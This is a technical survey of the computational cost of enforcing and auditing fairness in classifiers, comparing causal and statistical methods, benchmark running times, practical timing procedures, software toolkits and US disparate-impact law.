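An organisation that doesn't want to edit its records can instead enforce fairness during training, by searching only among classifiers that satisfy the constraint. This search can take far more computation than ordinary training, even for statistical constraints that need no causal graph. Checking a finished classifier can also be hard if it has to be fair to many groups at once.

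### Equal error rates

Equalized odds, a widely used statistical definition, requires a classifier to make errors at the same rates in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = woman), for y = 0 and y = 1

If a bank's classifier satisfies equalized odds, men and women who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one, and men and women who would default are as likely as each other to get one.

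The approach that needs the least computation is to train a classifier as usual and correct its decisions afterwards. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can fail badly. Suppose gender matches the label for 95% of people, and a test result matches it for 90%. The most accurate classifier uses only gender. A correction that uses only gender and the classifier's decisions can't recover the test result, so the only fair classifier it can produce is wrong half the time. Training under the fairness constraint would produce a classifier that uses the test and is wrong only 10% of the time.

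Training a classifier under equalized odds is intractable in general. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is hard even without a fairness constraint, so training methods usually minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss, which grows steadily as a prediction gets worse. The hinge loss is convex, so a program can reach its minimum by moving downhill from any starting point. Equalized odds is defined in terms of error counts, so adding it as a constraint makes the problem hard again.

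Assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about random logical formulas, Woodworth and colleagues prove that fair training takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the hinge loss may be almost 1/8 above the optimum and the groups' error rates may differ by almost 12.5 percentage points. They start from a population on which some linear rule is more than 90% accurate, but on which finding any rule noticeably better than guessing is believed to be hard. They then add a second group with only two kinds of people, chosen so that a classifier with low hinge loss and similar error rates in both groups must also predict well for the first group. A fast method for fair training would therefore find a rule with at most 46% errors on the hard population.

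A weaker constraint makes the problem easy. Equalized correlations requires a score R to satisfy

cov(R, S) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, S),

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. For linear scores, this is a single linear constraint. If the loss is squared error, there is even a formula that turns an ordinary regression into the best fair one using a few averages. In the dataset of 800 job applicants, an ordinary regression gives married engineering applicants of both genders a score of 50%. After the correction, the women get 57% and the men 44%. Reweighting had a similar effect when the classifier could use gender.

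### Auditing many subgroups

A classifier can satisfy parity for each sensitive attribute and still be very unfair to groups defined by combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women.

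With 18 two-valued attributes, there are about 387 million such groups, if a group can leave any attribute unspecified. Kearns and colleagues require every group g to satisfy

(share of people in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

The first factor prevents very small groups from failing the test by chance, but it also leaves them unprotected. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population cannot violate the constraint, even if the classifier rejects everyone in it.

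For classifiers that accept half of all people, Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In this problem, a learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ is positive but may be smaller than ε. The problem is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because the learner's rule only has to do better than random guessing.

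The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as labels and the sensitive attributes as inputs. If the classifier accepts 50% of people overall but 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, then predicting "accepted" for this group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 58% of the time. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate.

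Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as conjunctions ("female and over 40") and linear thresholds. Because auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, no polynomial-time audit can always find a violation when one exists, under standard assumptions. The equivalence also means that ordinary learning methods, which often do well on real data, can serve as audits. However, an audit of this kind that finds nothing may have missed an unfair group.

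### A sequence of weighted training runs

The reductions method, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, introduced, replaces constrained training with a series of ordinary training runs. For demographic parity, each round works as follows:

1. Set a penalty or bonus for accepting people from each group.
2. Convert these into row weights and train an ordinary classifier.
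3. Measure how far the classifier is from parity, and raise the penalty for whichever group it favours.
4. Stop if the average of all the classifiers so far is close enough to the best fair solution.

Suppose half the applicants are men, and the current penalty for accepting a man is 0.1, with an equal bonus for accepting a woman. Hired men and rejected women then get a weight of 0.9, while rejected men and hired women get 1.1. Kamiran and Calders's weights follow the same pattern but come from a formula, whereas this method keeps adjusting its weights based on the classifier's decisions.

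The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. The method also works for equalized odds constraints and doesn't need the sensitive attribute at decision time.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that for k groups, the method stops after at most

16 · B² · ln(2k + 1) / ν²

rounds, where ν is the permitted optimisation error and B limits the size of the penalties. On the training data, the error rate is then at most 2ν above that of the best fair classifier, and the constraint is off by at most (1 + 2ν)/B beyond the chosen tolerance. For two groups, this gives:

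| Extra error, at most | Extra unfairness, at most | Rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 1.2 million |
| 2 points | 5 points | 107 million |

Each round takes two training runs, one for the current penalties and one to check how close the average is to the optimum. The worst-case bound is too high to be practical, but Fairlearn, the open-source package that implements the method, stops after 50 rounds by default. Those 100 training runs take less than two minutes if the model trains in a second, but about four days if it trains in an hour.

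Increasing the number of groups from two to 30 multiplies the bound by only about 2.6. Small groups are more of a statistical problem than a computational one, because a classifier can satisfy parity on a group's few training rows and violate it on new data.

This method is consistent with the hardness result for equalized odds because its guarantee assumes that each training run finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is itself hard for linear classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees instead of an exact minimizer. On four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 rows, the method matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and correction after training, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting offered good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but often left a substantial gap between groups.

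A simpler version tries a grid of penalties and keeps the best classifier, which avoids random decisions. According to *BiMi Sheets*, the implementation in AIF360 works with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions. The gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit that the user sets, so a limit of 5 points permits a gap of 10. The number of training runs also grows quickly with the number of groups. With 10 values per dimension:

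| | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 10 runs | 1,000 runs |
| Equalized odds | 100 runs | 1 million runs |

Storing even one penalty per group is impractical when there are hundreds of millions of overlapping subgroups. Kearns and colleagues instead alternate between training a classifier and auditing it for the group it treats most unfairly. One version provably finishes in polynomial time, but the formula for the number of rounds gives about 105 million for 1,994 rows and tolerances of 0.05, and each round requires many training runs.

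They therefore tested a simpler version with no such guarantee, on 1,994 US communities with 122 attributes, 18 of them sensitive. Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. Each round fits small linear regressions, so 8,000 rounds should take a few minutes at a billion steps per second. The classifiers predicted which communities had high crime rates. Their error rates ranged from 21% with no detected unfairness to 12% with an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of 30%. These figures come from the training data, and the audit could have missed some unfair groups.

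### Bounding a path-specific effect

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, while keeping a path-specific effect between two bounds. Causal constraints like this one raise a different problem because the effect usually depends on several parameters multiplied together.

In the hiring data, the 4-point effect through marital status is a · b, where a = 0.2 is the gap between men's and women's marriage rates and b = 0.2 is the gap between married and unmarried applicants' hiring rates. The pairs a = 0.4, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 0.4 both give an effect of zero, but the point halfway between them is a = b = 0.2, the original unfair model. The set of fair models is therefore not convex, and a program that starts near one fair model may settle there and miss a better one elsewhere. The likelihood may also have several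 peaks.

The earlier repair by quadratic programming avoided this by keeping a fixed and changing only the hiring rates. Allowing both to change can produce a fair model that is closer to the data, but it complicates prediction because new applicants still come from the real population, where a is 0.2. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's value for any attribute whose distribution the constraint may have changed, and average over that attribute's possible values instead.

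Training under a fairness constraint is easy in a few cases. If the outcome model is a linear regression and only the direct effect of gender is unfair, that effect is the coefficient on gender, and setting it to zero is the same as dropping gender from the regression. For more flexible models, Nabi and Shpitser used rejection sampling, which draws candidate models at random and discards those that violate the fairness bounds. If only one draw in 1,000 is acceptable, each accepted model takes about 1,000 draws on average. On the COMPAS data, limiting the direct effect of race reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race reduced it to 64.0%.

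Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, rewrite the outcome model so that the unfair effect becomes a single coefficient. The salary example shows how. Offers followed the equation

offer = 30 + 3·experience + 1·S,

and men had two more years of experience on average. If every effect of gender is unfair, the same equation can be written as

offer = 42 + 3·(experience − average experience for that gender) + 7·S

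The value 7 is the whole effect of gender. Setting it to zero lowers the predicted offer for a man with 7 years of experience from 52 to 45, the same as for a woman with 5 years. This rewriting works for any identifiable effect that includes the direct path, and standard software can then fit the model. But the average experience also has to be estimated. If the program estimates it together with the other parameters, parameters still multiply one another, so the likelihood can still have several peaks.

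Nabi and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 simulated rows with a direct effect of 2.19. "Row weights" means the method also adjusts how much each row counts.

| Method | Remaining effect | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Original constrained method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Single coefficient | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Row weights | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Both | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Rewriting the constraint made the problem simpler but hardly reduced the error. Most of the improvement came with the methods that use row weights, which don't have to average over applicants' attributes. These methods train on past and new applicants together, so if applicants arrive one at a time, the model has to be retrained for each one.

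### Adjusting an unconstrained predictor

In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser avoid the constrained search altogether. They keep the distributions of the other attributes fixed, as the quadratic program does, and allow the predictor to be any function of its inputs. The unfair effect is then a weighted average of the predictions, E[C(z) · ψ(z)], where ψ(z) is the unconstrained prediction for someone with attributes z. The weights C(z) depend only on the graph and the distributions of the attributes. For squared error, the best predictor with zero unfair effect is

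ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − (unfair effect) · C(z) / E[C(z)²]

The computation consists of training one ordinary predictor, estimating the weights, and passing once over the rows. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, it involves solving a quadratic equation for each person and searching over a single number.

The solution depends on several conditions:

- The loss is squared error or cross-entropy.
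- The predictor is not restricted to a class such as linear functions or small trees.
- The causal graph is known, and the unobserved terms in its structural equations are independent of one another.
- Every combination of values that the formula needs can occur in the population.
- No attribute has to take two values at once, as education did in the earlier example of a "witness".

The adjusted predictor may not be linear. If it must be, the reductions method could probably enforce the constraint instead, since it handles weighted averages of predictions, but it would again require repeated training runs.

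The table shows how much the choice of paths matters in the hiring data. It gives the adjusted scores for squared error when the constraint covers both the direct path and the path through marital status, and when it covers only the path through marital status.

| Gender | Department | Marital status | Original | Both paths | Marital status only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Engineering | Married | 50% | 49.6% | 50% |
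| Man | Engineering | Unmarried | 30% | 29.6% | 30% |
| Man | Sales | Married | 30% | 26.4% | 30% |
| Man | Sales | Unmarried | 10% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Woman | Engineering | Married | 50% | 51.2% | 38% |
| Woman | Engineering | Unmarried | 30% | 31.2% | 38% |
| Woman | Sales | Married | 30% | 31.2% | 18% |
| Woman | Sales | Unmarried | 10% | 11.2% | 18% |

When both paths are constrained, the formula keeps the 20-point advantage of married applicants and cancels the effect by adding a direct advantage for women, which the original predictor did not have. Constraining only the path through marital status removes the marriage advantage for women but not for men, because the effect is defined for women. Both solutions satisfy their constraints exactly, but both still use marital status, so a firm that wanted to stop using it would accept neither.

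Men in sales also lose nine times as many points as men in engineering. Few men apply to sales, so their weights are large. If only 1% of men applied there, the weight would be 150 instead of 6, and small errors in estimating that 1% would change the scores considerably. The constraint applies only to scores, so decisions based on a cutoff may still be unfair.

### Proving that a finished classifier is fair

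One pass over a test set is enough to estimate a classifier's acceptance rates for a few groups. A formal verifier instead calculates the rates for a whole population, which the user describes with a probability model. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) treats checking fairness as program verification. A verifier can prove or disprove that a decision program is fair for the modelled population, just as it can prove that a program never divides by zero.

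Ghosh, Basu and Meel developed two later verifiers, both of which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites. The first, Justicia, uses stochastic satisfiability. It turns the classifier into a logical formula in which some variables are true with given probabilities and the solver chooses the values of others. For example, suppose a classifier hires anyone who applied to engineering or is married:

hired = engineering ∨ married

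In the hiring data, 25% of women applied to engineering and 40% are married, so the formula is true for 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 55% of women. It is true for 90% of men. If the solver can set the gender, it finds the most favoured group by maximising the probability that the formula is true, and the least favoured by minimising it, so the user doesn't have to list every combination when there are many sensitive attributes.

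The same calculation gives a path-specific effect when different probabilities are used. Giving women men's marriage rate raises their hiring rate to 1 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 70%, so the effect through marital status is 15 points. Given the graph and the probabilities, the causal part adds almost no computation here.

Evaluating the formula can take much longer. A program that tried every combination of 60 two-valued attributes, at a billion per second, would need 36 years. Solvers avoid much of this enumeration, but the problem is still hard in general. When the solver chooses the values of the sensitive attributes and the rest are random, the problem is among the hardest in NP^PP, the class that also came up for causal statements with sums.

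The second verifier handles linear classifiers, which add up points and accept anyone above a threshold. It represents dependences between attributes with a Bayesian network and tracks the probability of each running total instead of enumerating the inputs. If 60 independent attributes each add a whole number of points from 0 to 100, there are at most 6,001 possible totals, and the calculation takes about 720,000 steps. Dependences between attributes increase the number of steps, because the program must also store the values of attributes that influence later ones. Rounding the classifier's coefficients to whole points can introduce small errors.

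For many audits, random sampling from the same population model would be simpler. It works with any kind of classifier, and with a million simulated people per group, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.07 percentage points. An exact method is more useful when the gap is very close to a legal or contractual limit, or when there are too many groups to sample separately. Neither approach detects errors in the population model. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes monitoring the decisions of a system in use, which requires no population model but can reveal unfairness only after people have received decisions.

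### Where the cost comes from

| Method | Main source of the cost | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with equal error rates | Constraint and class of models together | Exponential in the worst case |
| Audit of many subgroups | Constraint | As hard as weak agnostic learning |
| Reductions method | Constraint | Repeated training runs |
| Maximum likelihood with a bounded path effect | Causal quantity | Nonconvex search |
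| Adjusted unconstrained predictor | Causal quantity | One predictor, plus models of other attributes |
| Formal verifier | Class of models | Exponential in the worst case, much less for linear classifiers |

The causal quantity accounts for most of the computation in only two of the six methods, and in one of those the amount is modest. Equal error rates are hard to enforce because the constraint is combined with a restricted class of models. Woodworth and colleagues note that when the class is unrestricted, an exact regression for squared error followed by a simple correction gives the best fair classifier. A bank that must use a linear scorecard may therefore face a harder optimisation problem than one that can use any model, even if neither uses a causal graph.

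## Measured running times of causal and statistical methods

Worst-case analysis can show how quickly a running time grows, but not how long a method will take on a particular dataset. The broadest test to time causal and statistical methods side by side is *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), which compared 18 variants of 13 methods for fair classification.

### The 2022 benchmark

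Seven of the variants change the training data, eight change how the classifier learns, and three correct its decisions afterwards. Only four of the 18 are causal, and all four change the data. Two are repair methods by Zhang, Wu and Wu: the quadratic program for path-specific effects and a simpler method that limits only the direct effect. The other two are Capuchin's MaxSAT and matrix factorisation methods. Babak Salimi, who led the work on Capuchin, also co-wrote the benchmark.

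Islam and colleagues ran the programs on samples of 100 to 31,000 rows from the Adult dataset, and then on versions with 2 to 10 attributes. They used one core of a laptop processor, with 8 gigabytes of memory. To find how much time each fairness method added, they summed the time for changing the data, training the classifier and correcting its decisions, then subtracted the time for plain logistic regression.

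The times appear only as curves, on a logarithmic axis marked from 1 to 1,000 seconds, so at these sizes the differences are between seconds and minutes. Reweighting was orders of magnitude faster than the causal methods. Methods that correct decisions after training were also fast, and extra attributes didn't slow them down, because they never read most of the attributes. However, their accuracy was on average 2–5% lower than that of other methods with the same fairness goal. For methods that change the training procedure, the number of rows affected running time more than the number of attributes did. The number of attributes mattered more for methods that change the data, and for several of these the time seemed to grow exponentially with it.

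Islam and colleagues attribute the slowness of the causal methods to the difficulty of discovering causal associations and to the NP-hardness of Capuchin's repairs, but neither explanation fits well. They took the causal graphs from earlier papers, so the times probably include no graph discovery, and Capuchin doesn't need a graph. An exact repair is also not NP-hard when the label has only two values, as in Adult. The benchmark left out independent coupling, the Capuchin method that needs the least computation, and ran the other two on a single core instead of in parallel. The results therefore show that these four programs were slow, but not that every causal constraint is slow to enforce.

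### Convex optimisation without causality

One of the slow methods, published by Calmon and colleagues in 2017, does not use causality. It aims for demographic parity by randomly changing some people's attributes and labels. An optimiser chooses the probability of each change under three conditions: the groups must end up with similar label rates, the data as a whole must stay close to the original, and no individual record may change too much. The user has to supply a function that measures how serious each change is.

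The optimisation problem is convex, but it can have an unknown for every pair of an old record and a new one. Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 possible records and about a million pairs, while 14 give about 268 million pairs. Islam and colleagues found that this method was slow and that its running time grew very quickly with the number of attributes.

*Towards Profiling Fair Classification Approaches*, a student project by Islam and Moumoulidou that preceded the benchmark, had found the same. It timed six statistical methods on up to 40,000 rows and 14 attributes of Adult. The running time of Calmon and colleagues' method grew almost exponentially with the number of attributes. The plots that include this method and another slow one have time axes that reach about 800 seconds for the test of rows and 400 for the test of attributes. The other four methods fit on axes that stop at about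 30 and 14 seconds.

### Why MaxSAT repair got faster

Capuchin's MaxSAT method got faster as the number of attributes increased. Islam and colleagues classed most of the attributes in Adult as admissible, so a new attribute usually split the rows into smaller groups, and the number of clauses for each group grows roughly with the square of its size. The table shows how quickly the groups shrink with 30,000 rows, if each admissible attribute has four values and the rows are spread evenly.

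| Admissible attributes | Groups | Rows per group | Total clauses, compared with one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7,500 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 469 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 29 | 1/256 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 2 | about 1/4,000 or less |

Adding an inadmissible attribute doesn't shorten the running time, because it leaves the groups the same size and can only increase the number of profiles in each. A short running time on a wide table can be a bad sign, because it may mean that most groups have only one row, which leaves the solver almost nothing to repair.

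### Gains in causal fairness

Islam and colleagues also measured the total effect of the sensitive attribute on each classifier's decisions. The table gives the size of this effect in percentage points, ignoring its direction. The statistical methods include a constrained logistic regression by Zafar and colleagues, which aims for demographic parity while limiting the loss of accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on Adult | Effect, Adult | Effect, Compas | Effect, German Credit |
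|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 84% | 16 | 27 | 13 |
| Reweighting | 77% | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Calmon and colleagues | 75% | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 82% | 2 | 17 | 18 |
| Zhang, Wu and Wu, path effects | 82% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Zhang, Wu and Wu, direct effect | 81% | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Capuchin, MaxSAT | 81% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Capuchin, matrix factorisation | 78% | 10 | 12 | 10 |

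All four causal methods reduced the effect on all three datasets, while the statistical methods were less predictable. Zafar and colleagues' method nearly eliminated the effect on Adult but increased it on German Credit. On Compas, the path-effects method reduced the effect from 27 points to 4, but its accuracy was only 59%, compared with 68% for plain logistic regression and about 55% for predicting that nobody would reoffend.

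The total effect is an imperfect measure because it includes influence through admissible attributes, which Capuchin is designed to leave in place. The advantage of causal methods is less clear for the direct effect. Reweighting reduced the direct effect from 5 points to 0 on Adult and from 13 to 1 on Compas, matching or beating most of the causal methods. On German Credit, reweighting raised it from 4 points to 9, while the path-effects method removed it. That dataset has only 1,000 rows, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

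The total effects for reweighting are also hard to reconcile with the other results. On Adult, the classifier had a precision of 64% (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) and found 21% of the people with high incomes. Since about 24% of people in the dataset have high incomes, it must have given about 8% of people a positive prediction. The ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions was 0.79, which implies a gap of about 2 percentage points. If nothing in the causal graph affects sex, the total effect should equal this gap, but the published figure is 14 points. The same calculation for Compas gives a gap of about 4 points, while the published effect is 22. Unless the graphs contain causes of sex and race that explain the difference, the benchmark understates how well reweighting did.

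### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to time causal and statistical fairness methods together. Recent benchmarks have other aims. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) built FairPrep to compare methods that change the training data, but only for fairness between groups. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2025), in *ABCFair*, compare methods applied before, during and after training, and adapt the comparison to how each problem is framed. *FAIR-CARE* (2025), which evaluates methods on healthcare data, describes most existing evaluations as focused on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

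Papers that introduce causal methods have some reason to leave statistical methods out of their running-time comparisons. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) points out that methods designed for demographic parity generally can't guarantee causal fairness. But readers need running times for both kinds of method to decide whether that guarantee justifies the extra computation.

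The closest recent comparison is from software testing, where *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) presents CausalFT, a method that uses a causal graph to generate inputs that reveal discrimination. Learning the graph took much less time than training the support vector machine used by a rival method, FairRF. CausalFT took slightly longer to produce 10,000 different test inputs than the same test generators did without a causal graph, but it found hundreds more fairness bugs in some cases. So a causal step can be a small part of the total running time, at least when the task is to find unfair decisions rather than to prevent them.

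### What published times leave out

Published running times usually cover one successful run with the settings already chosen. Someone applying the method to a new dataset may also need time for several other things.

**Graph discovery.** Islam and colleagues could use published graphs because Adult, Compas and German Credit are standard datasets. A firm with its own personnel records would have to add the time needed to run a discovery algorithm or have experts draw the graph. *CAFE*, which is about counterfactual prediction rather than fairness, more fairly includes graph estimation in its running times, though it excludes pretraining because users can reuse the pretrained model.

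Tuning a method by trying five settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 25 runs. At 40 seconds per run, that takes about 17 minutes; at 8 hours per run, it takes more than 8 days. Some methods also lack guidance on which settings to try. Islam and colleagues omitted the partial version of Capuchin's MaxSAT repair because they had no instructions for choosing the level of repair.

Zheng and colleagues left several methods out of their scaling plot because they couldn't finish running on even the smallest dataset. The omission is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the curves will underestimate the risk that a method won't finish.

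Islam and colleagues do not report how much memory the methods used. A program that needs more memory than the computer has will crash, or slow down drastically as the computer moves data to and from disk.

### Measuring the cost on a new dataset

A few small runs on the actual data are more informative than published times from another dataset. The following procedure takes an afternoon for most methods.

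1. Time the whole process, from the raw table to the final decisions, and record each stage separately. Include graph discovery if the project needs it. Time plain training and reweighting on the same machine for comparison.
2. Hold the attributes fixed and vary the rows, for example 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 drawn at random. If the time quadruples at each step, it grows in proportion to the rows. If it goes up sixteenfold, it grows with their square.
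3. Hold the rows fixed and vary the attributes, using at least three sizes. Keep a list of which attributes each run includes, and add admissible and inadmissible ones in separate tests.
4. Record peak memory for every run. On Linux, the command `/usr/bin/time -v` reports it.
5. Set a time limit in advance, and write down runs that exceed it or crash as results.
6. Repeat each run at least three times with different random samples, and report the range as well as the median.

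Varying the rows and attributes separately shows how each affects the running time. The row test may also show that the full dataset is unnecessary. In Islam and colleagues' experiments on the Adult dataset, most methods gave stable accuracy and fairness from about 1,000 rows onwards. If the same is true of a new dataset, a slow method can use a sample.

Running time depends on which attributes are used as well as how many. Vologdin and colleagues found that adding a third fairness criterion to a healthcare dataset noticeably changed the running time of two of their measures, because the new criterion grouped people by county and there are many more counties than age groups. A test that adds only two-valued attributes would not show this effect.

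Running times can vary widely, so each method needs to be timed over repeated runs. CAREFL, one of the methods timed in *CAFE*, took an average of 1,065 seconds on a dataset with 53 variables, with a standard deviation of 527 seconds. A single run could easily have taken 50% more or less time than the average.

### Extrapolating from small runs

Suppose a method takes 10 seconds with 8 attributes and 40 seconds with 10. One explanation is that the time doubles with each attribute, so that for d attributes it is

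10 · 2^(d − 8) seconds.

Another is a power law, in which the time grows with a fixed power of d:

10 · (d / 8)^6.21 seconds.

Both formulas fit the two measurements exactly, but they give very different predictions for a table with 28 attributes.

| Attributes | Doubling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
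| 14 | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 16 | 43 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 121 days | 6.7 hours |

A third measurement can distinguish between the two predictions, but 12 attributes may be too few, because the predictions differ by less than 30% at that size, which is within the normal variation of many programs. At 16 attributes, one prediction is more than three times the other, and the test takes less than an hour either way. Smaller sizes are less useful because loading the data and starting the program may take longer than running the method.

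Plotting running time on a logarithmic axis against the number of attributes on a linear one makes exponential growth, which appears as a straight line, easier to distinguish from a power law, which appears as a curve that flattens. The curves in Islam and colleagues' benchmark stop at 10 attributes, so their apparent exponential growth is weak evidence about running times at 30.

Memory use needs to be predicted in the same way, because a method can run out of memory before it becomes too slow. If the method uses 100 megabytes with 8 attributes and this also doubles with each added attribute, it needs 6.4 gigabytes with 14 attributes and 12.8 gigabytes with 15. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, it would fail at 15 attributes, even though the predicted running time is only about 21 minutes.

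A curve that fits the running times on one table well may not predict them on another. CAREFL took 143 seconds on a dataset with 15 variables and 981 seconds on one with 24. A power law through those two points predicts about 7 hours for 53 variables, but the actual average was about 18 minutes. The three datasets differ in more than size, so the number of variables alone was a poor predictor of running time. Test runs should therefore use subsets of the table the organisation wants to process, and the largest run should be as close to the full size as the time limit allows.

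## Choosing a method for a real system

Few organisations appear to use causal fairness methods. The two main explanations are that the methods need too much time and memory, and that an organisation would struggle to defend the causal graph and the list of admissible attributes on which the results depend.

### Why causal methods are rare

Mahajan gives the first explanation, that technical and computational complexity has limited adoption. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) also names high computational demands as an obstacle to using causal discovery. Some methods are that demanding. An organisation that first tried Capuchin's MaxSAT repair on a large table might wait eight hours, get no result and give up.

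But computation can't be the whole explanation, because some causal audits, such as the group comparisons in Mahajan's package, take only seconds. Mahajan lists obstacles that a faster computer would not remove, such as effects that cannot be determined from the data and a lack of methods for ruling out competing graphs.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation. They ran three discovery algorithms on the Adult dataset and looked for paths to salary from race, sex, age and marital status. PC found a direct arrow from sex and several indirect paths. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race. FCI found a fully directed path only from marital status. Binkytė and colleagues had used seven attributes from the same dataset and found no direct arrow from sex with either PC or GES. Someone could therefore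 challenge an audit by rerunning it with another algorithm or a different set of columns.

Learned graphs can also miss most of the real connections. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) tested four algorithms on heart-failure data against a benchmark graph with 27 connections. Each algorithm found between 6 and 10 of them. GES produced only one false connection but missed 21 real ones. In a fairness audit, a missed connection can hide a discriminatory path.

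Avoiding the causal graph also has drawbacks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) acknowledges that defining a graph is difficult, but argues that it forces practitioners to state assumptions they would otherwise leave implicit. A firm that relies on demographic parity, for example, assumes that no part of the gap between groups is legitimate. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) finds that evaluations without causal graphs underestimate fairness violations.

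Interviews with practitioners don't establish why organisations avoid causal fairness methods. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), practices ranged from no formal method to explicit fairness metrics, which only three participants reported using. Six participants treated fairness as negotiable. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), people who work on language-model systems gave security rules, data licences, unsupportive employers and lack of time as reasons for not using public measurement tools. These obstacles would also apply to causal methods, but neither study focused on causal methods, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have addressed the question.

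Legal requirements may matter more than either explanation. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that when a US regulator relaxed its fair-lending rules in 2026, two firms that sell fairness testing joined a lawsuit against the change because they expected demand to fall. If lenders stop even statistical testing once the law no longer requires it, few will pay for causal analysis, which no law has required.

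Computation can still rule out individual counterfactuals and exact repairs, but for group-level audits, defending the assumptions seems to be the larger obstacle.

### What the software offers

The two best-known fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, focus on statistical measures. Both can compare selection rates and error rates between groups and train classifiers with the reductions method, and AIF360 also includes Kamiran and Calders's weights. Aequitas checks disparities between groups against specified thresholds. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites it as an example of established auditing. None of these uses requires a causal graph.

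Causal work usually requires several packages. In Python, causal-learn runs discovery algorithms such as PC, FCI and GES, and pcalg does the same in R. DoWhy estimates effects from a graph the user supplies, and can test whether the data contradict the independences the graph implies. Mahajan's package measures causal unfairness but does not yet reduce it, and the paper that introduced it listed the code as forthcoming. The R package fairadapt uses a given graph to adjust training data.

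An engineer therefore has to connect these packages, convert graphs between their formats and keep their versions compatible. For a team that already uses Fairlearn, this work may take longer than running the analysis.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal measure in the United States is the four-fifths rule. A firm fails it if any protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate (*AgentFairBench*, 2026). The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio. In the dataset of 800 job applicants, it is 23% / 37% = 0.62, so the firm fails. The ratio is 0.90 within engineering and 0.82 within sales, so each department would pass on its own. College I, where one department favours men and the other favours women, has a ratio of exactly 1.

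The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and may soon abandon. In June 2026, the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they permit liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could continue to use the guidelines. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers can still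 be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, and under state and local laws.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the impact ratio can be calculated without true labels, which makes it practical for systems in use, but that it reveals little about whether a system judges qualifications correctly.

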